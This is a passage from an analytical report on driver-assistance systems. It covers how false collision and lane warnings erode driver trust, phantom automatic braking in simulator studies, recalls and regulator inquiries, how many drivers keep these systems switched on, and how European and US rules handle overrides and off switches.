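False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. While the alarm was silent, students with this system followed the ball less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. In theory, they had no reason to check it then, because the alarm never missed a failure. Overall, they also detected failures less well than students who had no help.

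This experiment can be criticized for using extreme systems, each of which made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler addressed this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), using signals that made both kinds. They had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3. A red signal beforehand meant that the digit was probably there, and a green signal meant that it probably was not. Compliance with red did not change when the researchers varied the accuracy of green between 75% and 95%. But when they varied the accuracy of red and kept green at 90%, reliance on green changed. When red was right in only 75% of cases, the students did not use green at all.

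The reason false alarms spread in this way is unclear. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people conclude the whole system is bad. Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally visible and told students after every image whether they had been right, but the pattern remained. They suggest instead that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear. They cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a much larger increase in false alarms.

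The evidence from drivers partly points the other way. Abe and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine other employees and a system that stayed silent in drives 7 to 9, although the car ahead braked hard. Trust fell further than it had after false alarms. The drivers also braked later in those silent drives than they did with no warning system installed, and the delay tended to be longer for those who had trusted the system more beforehand. Practice may explain some of that difference, because the drives without a system came last. Still, one would expect this result if the drivers had begun to wait for the alarm.

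Drivers could hardly overlook these misses, because a car braked hard in plain view and no warning sounded. On ordinary roads, an attentive driver who brakes in good time rarely finds out whether the system would have warned, but notices every false alarm. False alarms are also much more common, so they probably affect trust more in everyday driving, even if a single obvious miss reduces it more than a single false alarm does.

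The laboratory results also don't apply directly to cars. Failures or targets appeared in half of the trials, whereas real threats on the road are very rare. When Dixon's students stopped relying on the alarm, they checked the gauge, which took attention away from an equally important task. A driver who stops relying on a collision warning checks the road, which is already part of driving. Frequent false alarms could therefore make a driver less likely to brake when the warning sounds, but also less likely to look at a phone between warnings. Lees and Lee looked for a related effect and found that the type of system did not significantly change how much their drivers used the touchscreen, though each group had only eight distracted drivers.

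### Why lane warnings annoy more

Drivers can fully understand an alarm and still dislike it. Lane departure warning (LDW) is the clearest example, and American drivers switch off lane systems far more often than front crash systems.

Forward collision warning (FCW) activates when the gap to a vehicle ahead is too small or closing too fast. Lane departure warning (LDW) requires only that a tyre is on a line and the turn signal is off. Drivers often cross lines on purpose when they change lanes without signalling, cut a bend or move over to give a cyclist room, and each of these can trigger an unnecessary alarm. Kaß's explanation of collision alarms also applies here, because the driver knows the crossing is deliberate, while the system relies mainly on the turn signal to detect this.

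A commuter who changes lanes ten times on a 20-mile trip and signals nine times would get five lane warnings per 100 miles from the unsignaled changes alone, compared with one collision warning per 100 miles in the field test. The difference varies by system. The Teslas in the MIT study gave a collision warning about every 19 miles, and drivers may find warnings from such a sensitive system as tiresome as lane warnings.

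The base rate is also lower for lane warnings. If the commuter makes 500 trips a year and drifts dangerously once, 500 warnings are needless and one is real, so only about 0.2% of the warnings are real. Better cameras would not change this, because the system has read the line correctly every time. The commuter can stop the needless warnings by signalling, so LDW also serves as a reminder to signal, which is unwelcome to someone who sees no reason to signal on an empty road.

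Drivers in Lees and Lee's study responded more readily after unnecessary alarms, but the same may not hold for lane departure warning (LDW). The alarms in the study pointed to a car that could have become dangerous, while an LDW alarm during a deliberate lane change usually signals only what drivers already know they are doing. They may fully trust the system to sound at the next drift and still want the alarms to stop.

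## Braking and steering when nothing is wrong

A driver can ignore a needless beep, but needless braking slows the car whether or not the driver agrees, and someone following too closely may run into the back of it. A system should therefore have stronger evidence of danger before it brakes than before it warns. How much stronger depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how many drivers would respond to the warning.

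### How much evidence should trigger an action

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, given the sensor readings. Acting on a real threat avoids a harm L. Acting in a harmless situation has a cost c, which includes the driver's irritation and the risk of a rear-end crash. On average, acting gains p × L and loses (1 − p) × c, so it is worthwhile when

p > c ÷ (c + L)

A warning avoids harm only if the driver responds usefully. If r is the probability of a useful response, as in the earlier comparison of warnings and automatic braking, the harm avoided shrinks to r × L and the rule becomes

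p > c ÷ (c + r × L)

Suppose that a crash does 1,000 units of harm, needless braking does 20 and a needless warning does 1. These values are invented.

| Action | Calculation | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 20 ÷ 1,020 | 2% |
| Warn, when half of drivers respond usefully (r = 0.5) | 1 ÷ 501 | 0.2% |
| Warn, when a tenth of drivers respond usefully (r = 0.1) | 1 ÷ 101 | 1% |

If half of drivers heed the warning, the car should warn when the chance of danger reaches about 1 in 500 and brake when it reaches about 1 in 50. A car with both forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) behaves roughly this way as it approaches an obstacle.

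These thresholds are low because the invented numbers make a crash so much worse than the mistakes. If every activation came exactly at the braking threshold, the car would brake for nothing 50 times for each real danger. Few people would put up with that, so makers of real cars presumably treat needless braking as much worse, relative to a crash, than 20 units against 1,000.

The table's last row shows how distrust reduces a warning's benefit. Suppose the warning sounds when the chance of danger is 0.5%. If half of drivers respond, each warning does 2.5 units of good on average and about 1 unit of harm. If only a tenth respond, the good falls to 0.5 units, but the harm is still about 1 because an ignored beep is just as irritating. The designer can raise the threshold to 1%, but the system will then stay silent in situations where it used to help.

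A warning therefore loses value with every alarm that teaches drivers to ignore it, while an intervention keeps its value until the driver overrides it or switches it off. A driver who switches AEB off also avoids its needless braking, so the best threshold for other drivers doesn't change. A driver who overrides needless braking reduces c, but one who overrides justified braking gives up L.

Distrust of warnings strengthens the case for braking. If the car could either warn or brake but not both, braking would be the better choice when the chance of danger was above 3.7%, assuming half of drivers respond to warnings. If only a tenth respond, that threshold falls to 2.1%.

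The model leaves out several things. Lees and Lee found that drivers braked more readily after unnecessary alarms they could explain, so some ignored alarms do no damage. Needless braking can also do harm later. Suppose AEB has a 5% chance of preventing a crash over the rest of the car's life, which makes it worth 50 units, and one needless stop in ten leads the driver to switch it off. Each needless stop then loses another 5 units on average, which raises c to 25 and the braking threshold to 2.4%.

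The formula also treats p and L as fixed, although both change as the gap closes. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis at MIT, writes that an earlier warning is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensors are wrong or because the hazard goes away by itself. Jones proposed a cautious early alert followed by a more serious late one, with a display showing where the hazard was. In a simulator, drivers with this combination avoided hazards more effectively than drivers without early alerts.

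A mistaken early alert does fairly little harm compared with mistaken early braking. In the example of the car approaching a queue, waiting to brake until 20 metres instead of 25 would give AEB an extra quarter of a second of sensor data, but the car would hit the queue at 32 km/h instead of stopping in time.

### Drivers whose car brakes for nothing

Needless automatic braking is often called "phantom braking". Researchers at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany simulated it for 32 drivers aged 24 to 46 in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023). The simulator, a shortened Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform, controlled its own speed and steering on a country road, with a target speed of 100 km/h. A car ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed down. Just before the drivers passed it, the system treated the car as an obstacle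 in their path, gave a visual and audible collision warning, and braked at 5 m/s². The drivers could see a truck in the mirror. They could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

Half of the drivers had experience with driver assistance. The researchers gave this group an information sheet, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained how to override the system.

| What the driver did before the car stopped | Experienced and briefed | Inexperienced and not briefed | All |
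|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Did not move the foot | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Only seven drivers cancelled the braking, and the briefed group did no better than the other group. The seven took an average of 0.82 seconds to move their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the accelerator, and five of them hesitated on the way. Braking at 5 m/s², a car loses about 34 km/h in those 1.91 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h with a truck behind it would slow to about 66 km/h even if the driver successfully overrode the braking.

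The Ingolstadt researchers conclude that drivers in such a situation act by reflex rather than recalling what they have read. Pressing the accelerator while the car brakes is the opposite of what they have learned from years of driving. Most of the drivers seemed to agree, since 27 of the 32 thought driving schools should teach the correct response.

Deference could also explain some of the results. Twenty-six drivers took the warning as the sign that they needed to act. A driver who hears a collision alarm and feels the brakes come on has good reason to think that the car has detected something. If the driver then waits, or brakes too, they may be trusting the system rather than failing to control it. The nine who put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it seem more likely to have suspected an error without being sure enough to act on it.

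The 7 in 32 figure may not apply to ordinary driving with AEB on standby. The drivers had handed over both speed and steering before the braking began, and half of them had already experienced another failure in the same session, when the car ran wide in a bend. The experiment also had no group that received the false warning without the braking. Still, at least for the first time needless braking happens, the experiment gives little support to the idea that the driver's power to override it keeps the harm small.

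### What a pressed accelerator means

Drivers who can override automatic braking with the accelerator may do so by accident, a problem that warnings do not have. Braking throws the driver forward, and at 5 m/s² the right foot presses forward with a force of about half its weight. If the foot is already on the accelerator, it may push the pedal further down without the driver intending it.

*Automatic Emergency Brake System*, from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, describes test drives in which drivers passed a roadside structure several times without incident before a cube-shaped object flew out in front of the car and triggered the brakes. The researchers recorded pedal use, steering and eye movements. They wanted to know, among other things, whether drivers would jerk the steering wheel, how they would react to braking for no apparent reason, and how the car should hand back control.

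In the system they describe, the accelerator does not work during emergency braking, but a driver who doesn't realize their foot is still on it will accelerate as soon as the brakes release. After several trials, the designers required drivers to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car would drive off. The university describes its tests of false activations but gives no results, so its account helps explain the pedal design but doesn't show how many drivers cope with a false activation.

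The Munich arrangement protects drivers from accelerating by accident, but someone who knows that the braking is a mistake cannot stop it with the accelerator. The Ingolstadt car let drivers override the braking with the accelerator, but few did. Truck makers also have to decide whether the accelerator should override the braking. A Kenworth service bulletin describes a software update that gave AEB "additional overrides and exit conditions" for following objects at close range. NHTSA asked the maker of Freightliner trucks in *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) how far a driver must press the accelerator to override the braking, and whether the driver must first release it completely.

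### Recalls and inquiries

Needless braking on real roads has several causes, and Lees and Lee's distinctions between kinds of needless warnings apply here too. One cause is software that brakes too early. In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their front camera software could brake "earlier than the operator's expectation", according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026).

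Hyundai received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. The company started investigating in January 2025 after an owner's complaint and reproduced the braking in its own fleet that June. It attributed the problem to cautious tuning, and its new software is meant to brake at the time and distance from the vehicle ahead that drivers expect.

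In this unwanted intervention, as in the unwanted warnings Kaß studied, the system predicted a collision and the driver did not. Braking later should reduce such events, but it could also reduce protection. In the queue example, braking 0.15 seconds later raised the impact speed from 32 to 41 km/h. Hyundai does not say how much later its vehicles will brake.

In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because of a radar software error. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the software in some Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks did not save its settings. It went back to a default that placed the radar further to the left than it really was, so a stopped or slow vehicle in the left lane could appear to be in the truck's path. Paccar estimates that only 0.1% of the recalled trucks have the defect. It had received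 eight reports and eight warranty claims, and no reports of injuries.

In other cases the driver can know exactly why the truck brakes. Daimler Truck North America's letter *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) warned owners that a roadside feature at an overpass near Louisville can set off emergency braking in the southbound lanes. The company advised them to avoid the overpass or use the far-right lane, where braking seemed least likely, and to be ready to override the system in any other lane. Such an explanation might preserve a driver's trust in a system that only warns, but when a system brakes, it doesn't help the driver of the car behind, who hasn't been told about the problem.

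The overpass letter concerns Daimler's Detroit Assurance system, which is also the main subject of a wider NHTSA inquiry into Freightliner and Western Star trucks. When the inquiry opened in 2023, drivers had described braking that ranged from a brief touch to a complete stop in the travel lane, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking*. Daimler has told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph.

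NHTSA moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage in October 2025. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counted 347 trucks with reports that may relate to the defect, including 24 reports of a crash, 13 of an injury and one of a death. The three versions of Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, but another maker's system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. Because the trucks were otherwise alike, this suggests that much needless braking comes from particular designs and is avoidable in automatic braking. However, OnGuard might also miss more real dangers, which a claim rate would not show.

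Honda has faced two similar inquiries. According to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*, the company knew of 1,991 possibly related reports on those models and suggested that some customers had not understood the braking system. NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents from all its sources. The second inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers the Insight and Passport.

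| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 9 | 4 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 14 | 24 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | 2.99 million | 1,991 (known to Honda) | 7 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 16 | 3 |

### What complaint counts leave out

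These counts do not show which system activates needlessly most often, because nobody knows how far the vehicles had driven or how many needless activations went unreported. The trucks have more reports per vehicle, but they could still have far fewer per mile. For example, if the Hyundais, some of them only weeks old, had averaged 10,000 miles each and the older trucks 300,000, Hyundai would have one report per 11 million miles and the trucks one per 216 million.

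Publicity also changes how many people complain, as a large inquiry into Tesla showed. Owners had reported phantom braking, meaning sudden slowing under adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes as "separate and distinct" from AEB. The regulator had 314 complaints when it opened the inquiry in February 2022, and the total eventually reached 1,182. It noted that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. New complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022, but fading publicity may also have contributed to the fall.

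Including Tesla's own records, 25,900 of the 695,000 cars had a report, or about 370 per 10,000, which is more than 20 times the highest rate in the table. But NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists.

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows across the surface, and pressing the accelerator to override the braking. In the Ingolstadt simulator, by contrast, most drivers let the car stop. Many Tesla drivers may have experienced the slowing before, and people who complain to a regulator are probably surer than others that the car was wrong. The Tesla drivers also had less reason to believe there was a hazard. NHTSA points out that AEB comes with collision warnings, and the Ingolstadt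 drivers heard one. If a false warning makes false braking more convincing, the usual design, which warns before it brakes, could discourage drivers from overriding the car's mistakes.

Measuring the actual rate of needless braking would require data from the vehicles. In its 2026 letter to Daimler, NHTSA asks for much of this data, including the speed, duration and force of stored braking events, and for any requirements for the false-positive rate. It also asks for the system's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real threats that a system detects against the share of harmless situations in which it acts, for every possible threshold. With that curve and estimates of c and L, an engineer could tell whether a braking threshold was too low, which a count of complaints cannot show.

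The four cases in the table add up to 78 reported crashes, far fewer than AEB appears to prevent. In the 2025 PARTS study, 115,248 cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead, 49% fewer than expected without it, which implies that AEB prevented about 110,000 such crashes. The two counts cover different vehicles and many crashes surely went unreported, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be far below 110,000. PARTS's check with a different control crash also suggests that AEB does not make cars much more likely to be hit from behind overall. The balance could be worse for a particular model with bad software.

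### Needless steering

There is much less evidence about steering. The IIHS drivers who found active lane keeping uncomfortable were judging a feature that steered for long stretches, and the Tsukuba students who disliked the steering block had felt a wheel that would not turn. Neither group was reacting to a momentary push in the wrong direction.

Lane departure prevention (LDP) can steer the car unnecessarily even when its sensors make no error. On camera, a driver who moves partly over the centre line to pass a cyclist, without signalling, looks like one who is drifting. A lane departure warning (LDW) would only annoy that driver, but LDP would steer the car back towards the cyclist until the driver resisted.

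The threshold formula suggests how gentle a steering correction should be. For each dangerous drift, the commuter in the earlier example deliberately crossed a line 500 times without signalling. If preventing the drift is worth 1,000 units, steering at every crossing is worthwhile only if a needless correction does less than 2 units of harm. That limit is twice the harm assumed for a beep and a tenth of the harm assumed for needless braking. A brief correction that the driver can easily overpower might meet it, but a hard pull on the wheel probably would not.

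Drivers may also find needless steering easier to correct than needless braking. In the other half of the Ingolstadt experiment, the car failed to steer enough in a bend and ran into the oncoming lane. Of the 31 drivers who had left the steering to the car, 30 responded only by steering back, and the other steered and braked. They began to move their hands after 0.37 seconds on average, then took another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering. With LDP alone, drivers should already have their hands on the wheel. Because the car failed to steer and another car was approaching, the result is weak evidence of how drivers would judge an unwanted correction. But the drivers did respond to a wrong path with a movement they had practised for years, and few of them managed to do that when the car braked for no reason.

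Unneeded steering can cause harm even when the driver can correct it. If LDP moves the car towards a cyclist at half a metre per second and the driver starts to resist after 0.4 seconds, the car is 20 centimetres closer by then.

### Whether drivers tolerate fewer false interventions

None of these experiments tested whether drivers would tolerate fewer false interventions than false warnings, though it seems obvious that they would. A direct test would give two groups of drivers the same sensor errors at the same rate, as beeps for one group and as braking for the other, and then let them decide whether to keep the system. The Tsukuba experiments compared warnings with actions but included no errors. Lees and Lee tested needless warnings without needless braking, and the Ingolstadt study combined the two.

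The indirect evidence is clearer about regulators and carmakers. In the field test that Lees and Lee cite, a collision warning system gave 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles, or about one every 220 miles. Suppose again that the recalled Hyundais had driven 10,000 miles each, and that owners reported only one in a hundred needless brakings. The cars would then have braked needlessly about once every 112,000 miles, about 500 times less often than the warning system gave a false alarm. Hyundai still recalled them. But a recall also has to protect the driver behind, who chose neither the car nor its settings, so it may reflect a stricter standard than the owner's.

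Owners might even be more forgiving of some needless braking than of needless beeps. An attentive driver usually knows when a warning was pointless, but may not recognize needless braking. In the Ingolstadt simulator, seven drivers added their own braking to the car's, and two did not realize that they needed to intervene. A driver who believes that the car prevented a crash could trust it more, even though the braking was needless.

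How often false alarms happen matters as well as how much drivers dislike each one. By the invented figures, one needless braking is as bad as 20 needless warnings. But at the rates above, a driver would get about 500 false warnings for each needless braking, so the warnings together would be 25 times as bad. Drivers could therefore dislike a needless braking far more than a false warning and still have more reason to switch off the warnings.

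## Switching systems off and overriding them

Drivers who dislike a warning or an intervention can often switch the system off, or cancel an intervention under way with a pedal or the steering wheel. These choices are stronger evidence of trust or distrust than questionnaire answers because drivers give up some protection by making them. But many people never change a setting, so the activation rate (the share of equipped cars with a system switched on) also depends on the factory setting.

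Suppose that 60% of drivers would rather have a certain system on. If s is the share of dissatisfied drivers who bother to change the setting, then:

Activation rate if the system starts on = 1 − 0.4 × s

Activation rate if the system starts off = 0.6 × s

| Dissatisfied drivers who change the setting | System starts on | System starts off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 80% | 30% |
| A quarter | 90% | 15% |

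Drivers with the same opinions of a system can produce an activation rate of 90% or 15%, depending on whether it starts on or off. The rate tends to overstate how many drivers want a system that starts on and to understate how many want one that starts off.

### Activation rates since 2016

In one of the first counts, published in 2016, Reagan and McCartt checked 184 Hondas brought to dealerships for service. All but one had forward collision warning (FCW) on, while only a third had lane departure warning (LDW) on. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, compare this with data from the crash recorders of 150 newer Hondas. The front system was on in 149 and the lane system in 73.

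The recorders store the settings from the last five seconds before a crash, so they show what drivers use on the road, which might differ from the settings counted at dealerships. The sample could be biased because all the cars had crashed, but lane systems prevent too few crashes for this to change the result much.

According to Cox and colleagues, Flannagan and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers of General Motors vehicles kept forward collision warning on more often than lane departure warning. A 2016 count in the Washington area covered 983 vehicles from nine makers, as IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports.

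Seven years later, Cox and colleagues found a much higher rate for lane systems. From August to October 2023, observers at ten dealerships around Washington recorded the settings of 2,384 cars from six makers, model years 2017 to 2023. They counted only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, and excluded cars driven fewer than 100 miles because their owners had had little time to form a preference.

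| Count | Cars | Front system on | Lane system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and McCartt, Hondas | 184 | More than 99% | A third |
| Nine makers, 2016 | 983 | 93% | 51% |
| Wiacek and colleagues, crashed Hondas, 2017–2021 | 150 | 99% | 49% |
| Cox and colleagues, six makers, 2023 | 2,384 | 96% | 87% |

The 2023 figure for front systems comes from only 293 cars, 12% of the sample. On most newer cars from these makers, automatic emergency braking (AEB) either cannot be turned off or comes back on at the next start, so counting how many had it on would reflect the makers' design rather than drivers' preferences.

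Averages for lane systems also hide large differences between makes. Nearly all the cars in the 2023 count had lane departure prevention (LDP) as well as a warning, and drivers could usually leave both on, leave only the warning on, or turn both off.

| Make | Cars with LDP | Steering on | Warning only | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 325 | 35% | 42% | 22% |
| Honda | 374 | 56% | 19% | 25% |
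| Hyundai | 192 | 58% | 7% | 34% |
| Kia | 41 | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Mazda | 706 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Volvo | 724 | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| All | 2,362 | 76% | 11% | 13% |

Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the cars because the researchers spent twice as long at their dealerships. Without those two makes, the activation rate for lane systems falls from 87% to 73%. That is still well above the 51% recorded in 2016, and the rates for Ford, Honda and Volvo cars with LDP all rose between the two counts.

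### Whether drivers prefer steering to a warning

After allowing for make, age, mileage and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimated that cars with lane departure prevention were 54% more likely to have their lane system on than cars with lane departure warning alone. They conclude that drivers are comfortable with a car that helps to keep its lane and prefer this to a warning alone. If so, drivers would value the help itself rather than just tolerate it for the sake of safety.

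The estimate includes only 22 cars with LDW alone. Twelve were Mazdas, and all of them had it on, as did 99% of the Mazdas with LDP. The other ten were Hyundais, and only one had it on, compared with 66% of the Hyundais with LDP. The whole difference therefore comes from ten Hyundais at one dealership. If five of them had had LDW on, the activation rate for cars with LDW alone would have been 77% instead of 59%.

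Those ten cars are still some evidence. Both kinds of Hyundai give lane warnings mainly by sound and have a button to turn the system off, so neither feature explains the gap between them. A gap that wide would also rarely arise by chance. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which models they included.

A Swedish survey with far more warning-only systems found no such preference. Klingegård and Larsson recruited 1,822 drivers through Facebook in 2021 and asked which systems they had and used. Of the 997 with lane departure warning, 76% said they used it, compared with 72% of the 636 with lane keeping assistance. This small difference could be due to chance. The answers are self-reported, and the survey described lane keeping as continuous help, so some drivers may have been thinking of lane centering.

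The choices of drivers who have both a warning and automatic steering seem more informative, but they depend on the factory setting. More Ford drivers had only the warning on than had the steering on, while almost all Mazda drivers had the steering on. Drivers of the two makes probably don't differ that much in how they feel about automatic steering. The gap may come partly from how well each system steers and partly from what each maker switches on before delivery.

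In cars that can steer without giving a lane warning, drivers might also choose lane departure prevention (LDP) to avoid the warning. Cox and colleagues group all cars with LDP on together, whether or not the warning is also on. Researchers would need to count cars set to steer without a warning separately to tell whether drivers wanted the steering or mainly wanted to avoid the warning.

The 2016 count gives a rough idea of how much of the later increase could come from adding steering. In that count, 44% of the cars had LDP, and they were 35% more likely than cars with LDW alone to have their lane system on. Since the overall rate was 51%, this implies that about 44% of cars with LDW alone and 60% of cars with LDP had the system on. By 2023, 99% of the cars had LDP. If nothing else had changed, the overall rate would have risen from 51% to about 60%, about a quarter of the actual increase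 to 87%.

There is better evidence that most drivers don't object to intervention. Some Hyundais and Kias let drivers turn off automatic braking but keep the front collision warning, and only 5% of those Hyundais and 3% of those Kias were set that way. If many drivers wanted a warning but distrusted automatic braking, those shares should be higher, though drivers whose cars have never braked needlessly have little reason to look for the setting.

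How well a system intervenes also seems to matter. Cox and colleagues cite research by Reagan and others in which drivers more often left on the lane departure prevention (LDP) systems that steered earlier and prevented more drifts. This suggests that drivers don't simply want as little intervention as possible.

### Beeps, vibrations, buttons and menus

Drivers accept the same lane warning more readily when they feel it than when they hear it. In the 2016 count, 54% of systems with a vibrating seat or steering wheel were on, compared with 46% of those with a sound. In the General Motors study, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Lane departure warning was on about twice as much in the car that offered this choice as in one that could only beep.

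By 2023, the two makers that still relied on sound, Hyundai and Kia, had the lowest activation rates, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). Everyone in the car can hear from a beep that the driver has crossed a line, but only the driver feels a vibration, which may be one reason why drivers mind vibrations less. Sound also suggests an urgency that most lane crossings do not have.

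Carmakers also made lane systems harder to turn off. In 2016, drivers could switch off almost all of them with one press of a button. The exception was the Volvo XC90, which required several steps in a menu, and 86% of those cars had the system on. In 2023, slightly more than half of the cars used a menu. The system was on in 93% of those cars, compared with 81% of cars with a button. After adjustment, systems with a menu were 15% more likely to be on.

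Putting the setting in a menu can raise the activation rate without changing drivers' opinions of the system, because fewer dissatisfied drivers change it. It cannot have much effect where few drivers are dissatisfied. In Mazdas with a button that switches the lane system off until the driver turns it on again, 99% of systems were still on.

These changes could account for much of the increase since 2016. LDP alone might have produced an activation rate of 60%, and menus on half of the cars would raise that to about 64%. A complete change from sound to vibration, which made a system 16% more likely to be on in the 2016 count, would raise it to about 74%. That is close to the 73% for the four makers other than Mazda and Volvo. The calculation overstates the effect of vibration, since some cars already had it in 2016 and some still beeped in 2023, but it shows that the rate could have risen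 a lot without drivers coming to like automatic steering more.

Making drivers open a menu to turn a system off probably prevents more crashes when the system steers than when it only warns, even if the menu raises the activation rates of both systems equally. A driver who dislikes lane departure warning (LDW) but never gets round to turning it off can still ignore every alert. If the same driver never gets round to turning off lane departure prevention (LDP), the car will still correct a dangerous drift.

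One check of the settings can also miss drivers who switch a system off for part of a trip. In 254 of the Mazdas, a button turned off several assistance systems until the next start, but the observers recorded the lasting setting in the menu. All of these cars counted as on, even if their drivers pressed the button every time they drove. Leaving them out lowers the overall share of lane systems counted as on only from 87% to 85%.

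The Swedish answers suggest that occasional use is common. Of the drivers who said they used lane keeping assistance, 32% always had it on, 25% often did and 29% sometimes did. Many said they had wanted to use it but had to turn it off in some situations, most often in bad weather (48%) and glare (45%). Drivers who had not run into such situations were about twice as likely to say that they had never turned it off for spoiling the drive. Among the Swedish drivers, switching off was partly a reaction to poor performance rather than a rejection of automatic steering.

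### Speed warnings as a further test

Cox and colleagues studied speed warning systems, which show the speed limit and can warn a driver who exceeds it. Unlike systems that brake or steer, these systems do not slow the car. Of 1,214 cars with such a system, 70% had the visual warning on. Of the 763 that could also warn with a sound, 14% had the sound on. Among Volvos, the figures were 90% for the visual warning and 15% for the sound.

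Both signals only advise the driver, so a preference for systems that act cannot explain this gap. The gap is also much larger than any difference between LDW and LDP outside the ten Hyundais. Evidently, whether the car intervenes can matter less than whether a signal makes a noise, how often it does so and whether it is on by default.

Factory settings probably explain part of the low figure for audible warnings. According to its manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 comes with the speed-limit display on and the warning off. In the 2023 count, 77% of Mazdas had that combination, 22% had the visual warning on, and 2% had the audible warning on. The visual warning is on by default in at least some of the Hondas, and 78% of Hondas with a speed warning had the visual warning on.

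Audible speed warnings look much more popular when people say what they would do. In a survey by Reagan and Cicchino, more than 60% of drivers were open to keeping one on. Both the survey and the observers' count could be right. If 60% of drivers want the sound but it is off by default, and a quarter of those drivers turn it on, the activation rate will be 15%, close to what the observers found. The respondents may also have overestimated their patience with the sound, since most had probably never driven with such a warning.

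Drivers also care how far over the limit they are when the warning starts. In the same survey, 80% would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% at 1 or 2 mph over. Cox and colleagues know the factory settings for some Mazda and Honda models, and on those the warning starts at the limit. At that setting, many American drivers would hear it on most trips, much as they hear a lane departure warning every time they change lanes without signaling.

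### Overriding an intervention

Drivers who switch a system off reject all its later actions, while those who override it reject only the current one. Drivers override LDP by turning the wheel against its correction. The input that overrides AEB varies by maker, but it is often a firm press on the accelerator and can also be a sharp turn of the wheel. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, accepts any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, and gives pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the turn signal as examples.

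Drivers keep final control when they can overpower steering assistance. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that a driver be able to override a corrective steering action with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The steering block in Inagaki and Itoh's simulator would fail this requirement because it cancelled the driver's steering altogether.

The students accepted that block less readily than a warning, perhaps because it stopped a movement they had chosen. Activation rates cannot show whether this explanation is right, because the lane systems in the counts still let drivers steer for themselves.

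An easy override also gives drivers less reason to switch a system off. The commuter in the earlier example crosses a line without signalling once on each of 500 trips a year. If LDP remembers its setting, the commuter can avoid all 500 corrections by switching it off once in the menu, but it will then not correct the one dangerous drift. If LDP comes back on at every start, the commuter would have to switch it off 500 times, and it would be easier to signal or hold the wheel for a moment. LDP would then stay on and still correct the dangerous drift.

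This works less well for a warning, because a beep has already annoyed the driver by the time they can respond to it. If the warning comes back on at every start, an annoyed driver can only signal, put up with it or turn it off again. AEB seldom brakes needlessly, but when it does, few drivers may manage to override it, as happened in the Ingolstadt simulator. The off switch may therefore be the only control over emergency braking that many drivers can use.

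### What European and American rules allow

European and American rules both require emergency braking to be on at the start of every trip, but they differ in how much control the driver has after that.

| Rule | Warning | Override | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 (AEB in cars) | At least 0.8 seconds before braking, if time allows | Any action showing that the driver is aware | Allowed, with at least two deliberate actions |
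| EU General Safety Regulation (AEB and emergency lane keeping) | The driver can easily silence the sound | Must be possible | One system at a time, in several steps |
| US standard FMVSS 127 (AEB) | A sound and a red symbol | No requirement | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

Under the EU regulation, a driver who dislikes only the noise can silence it and keep the braking or steering, and a driver who dislikes the intervention can override it or switch it off until the next start. The EU also requires new cars to have a speed warning that begins with a visual signal and can escalate to a sound or vibration. This warning, too, comes back on at every start, so its setting at the start of a trip does not show whether drivers accept it. Researchers would have to record how often drivers turn it off again.

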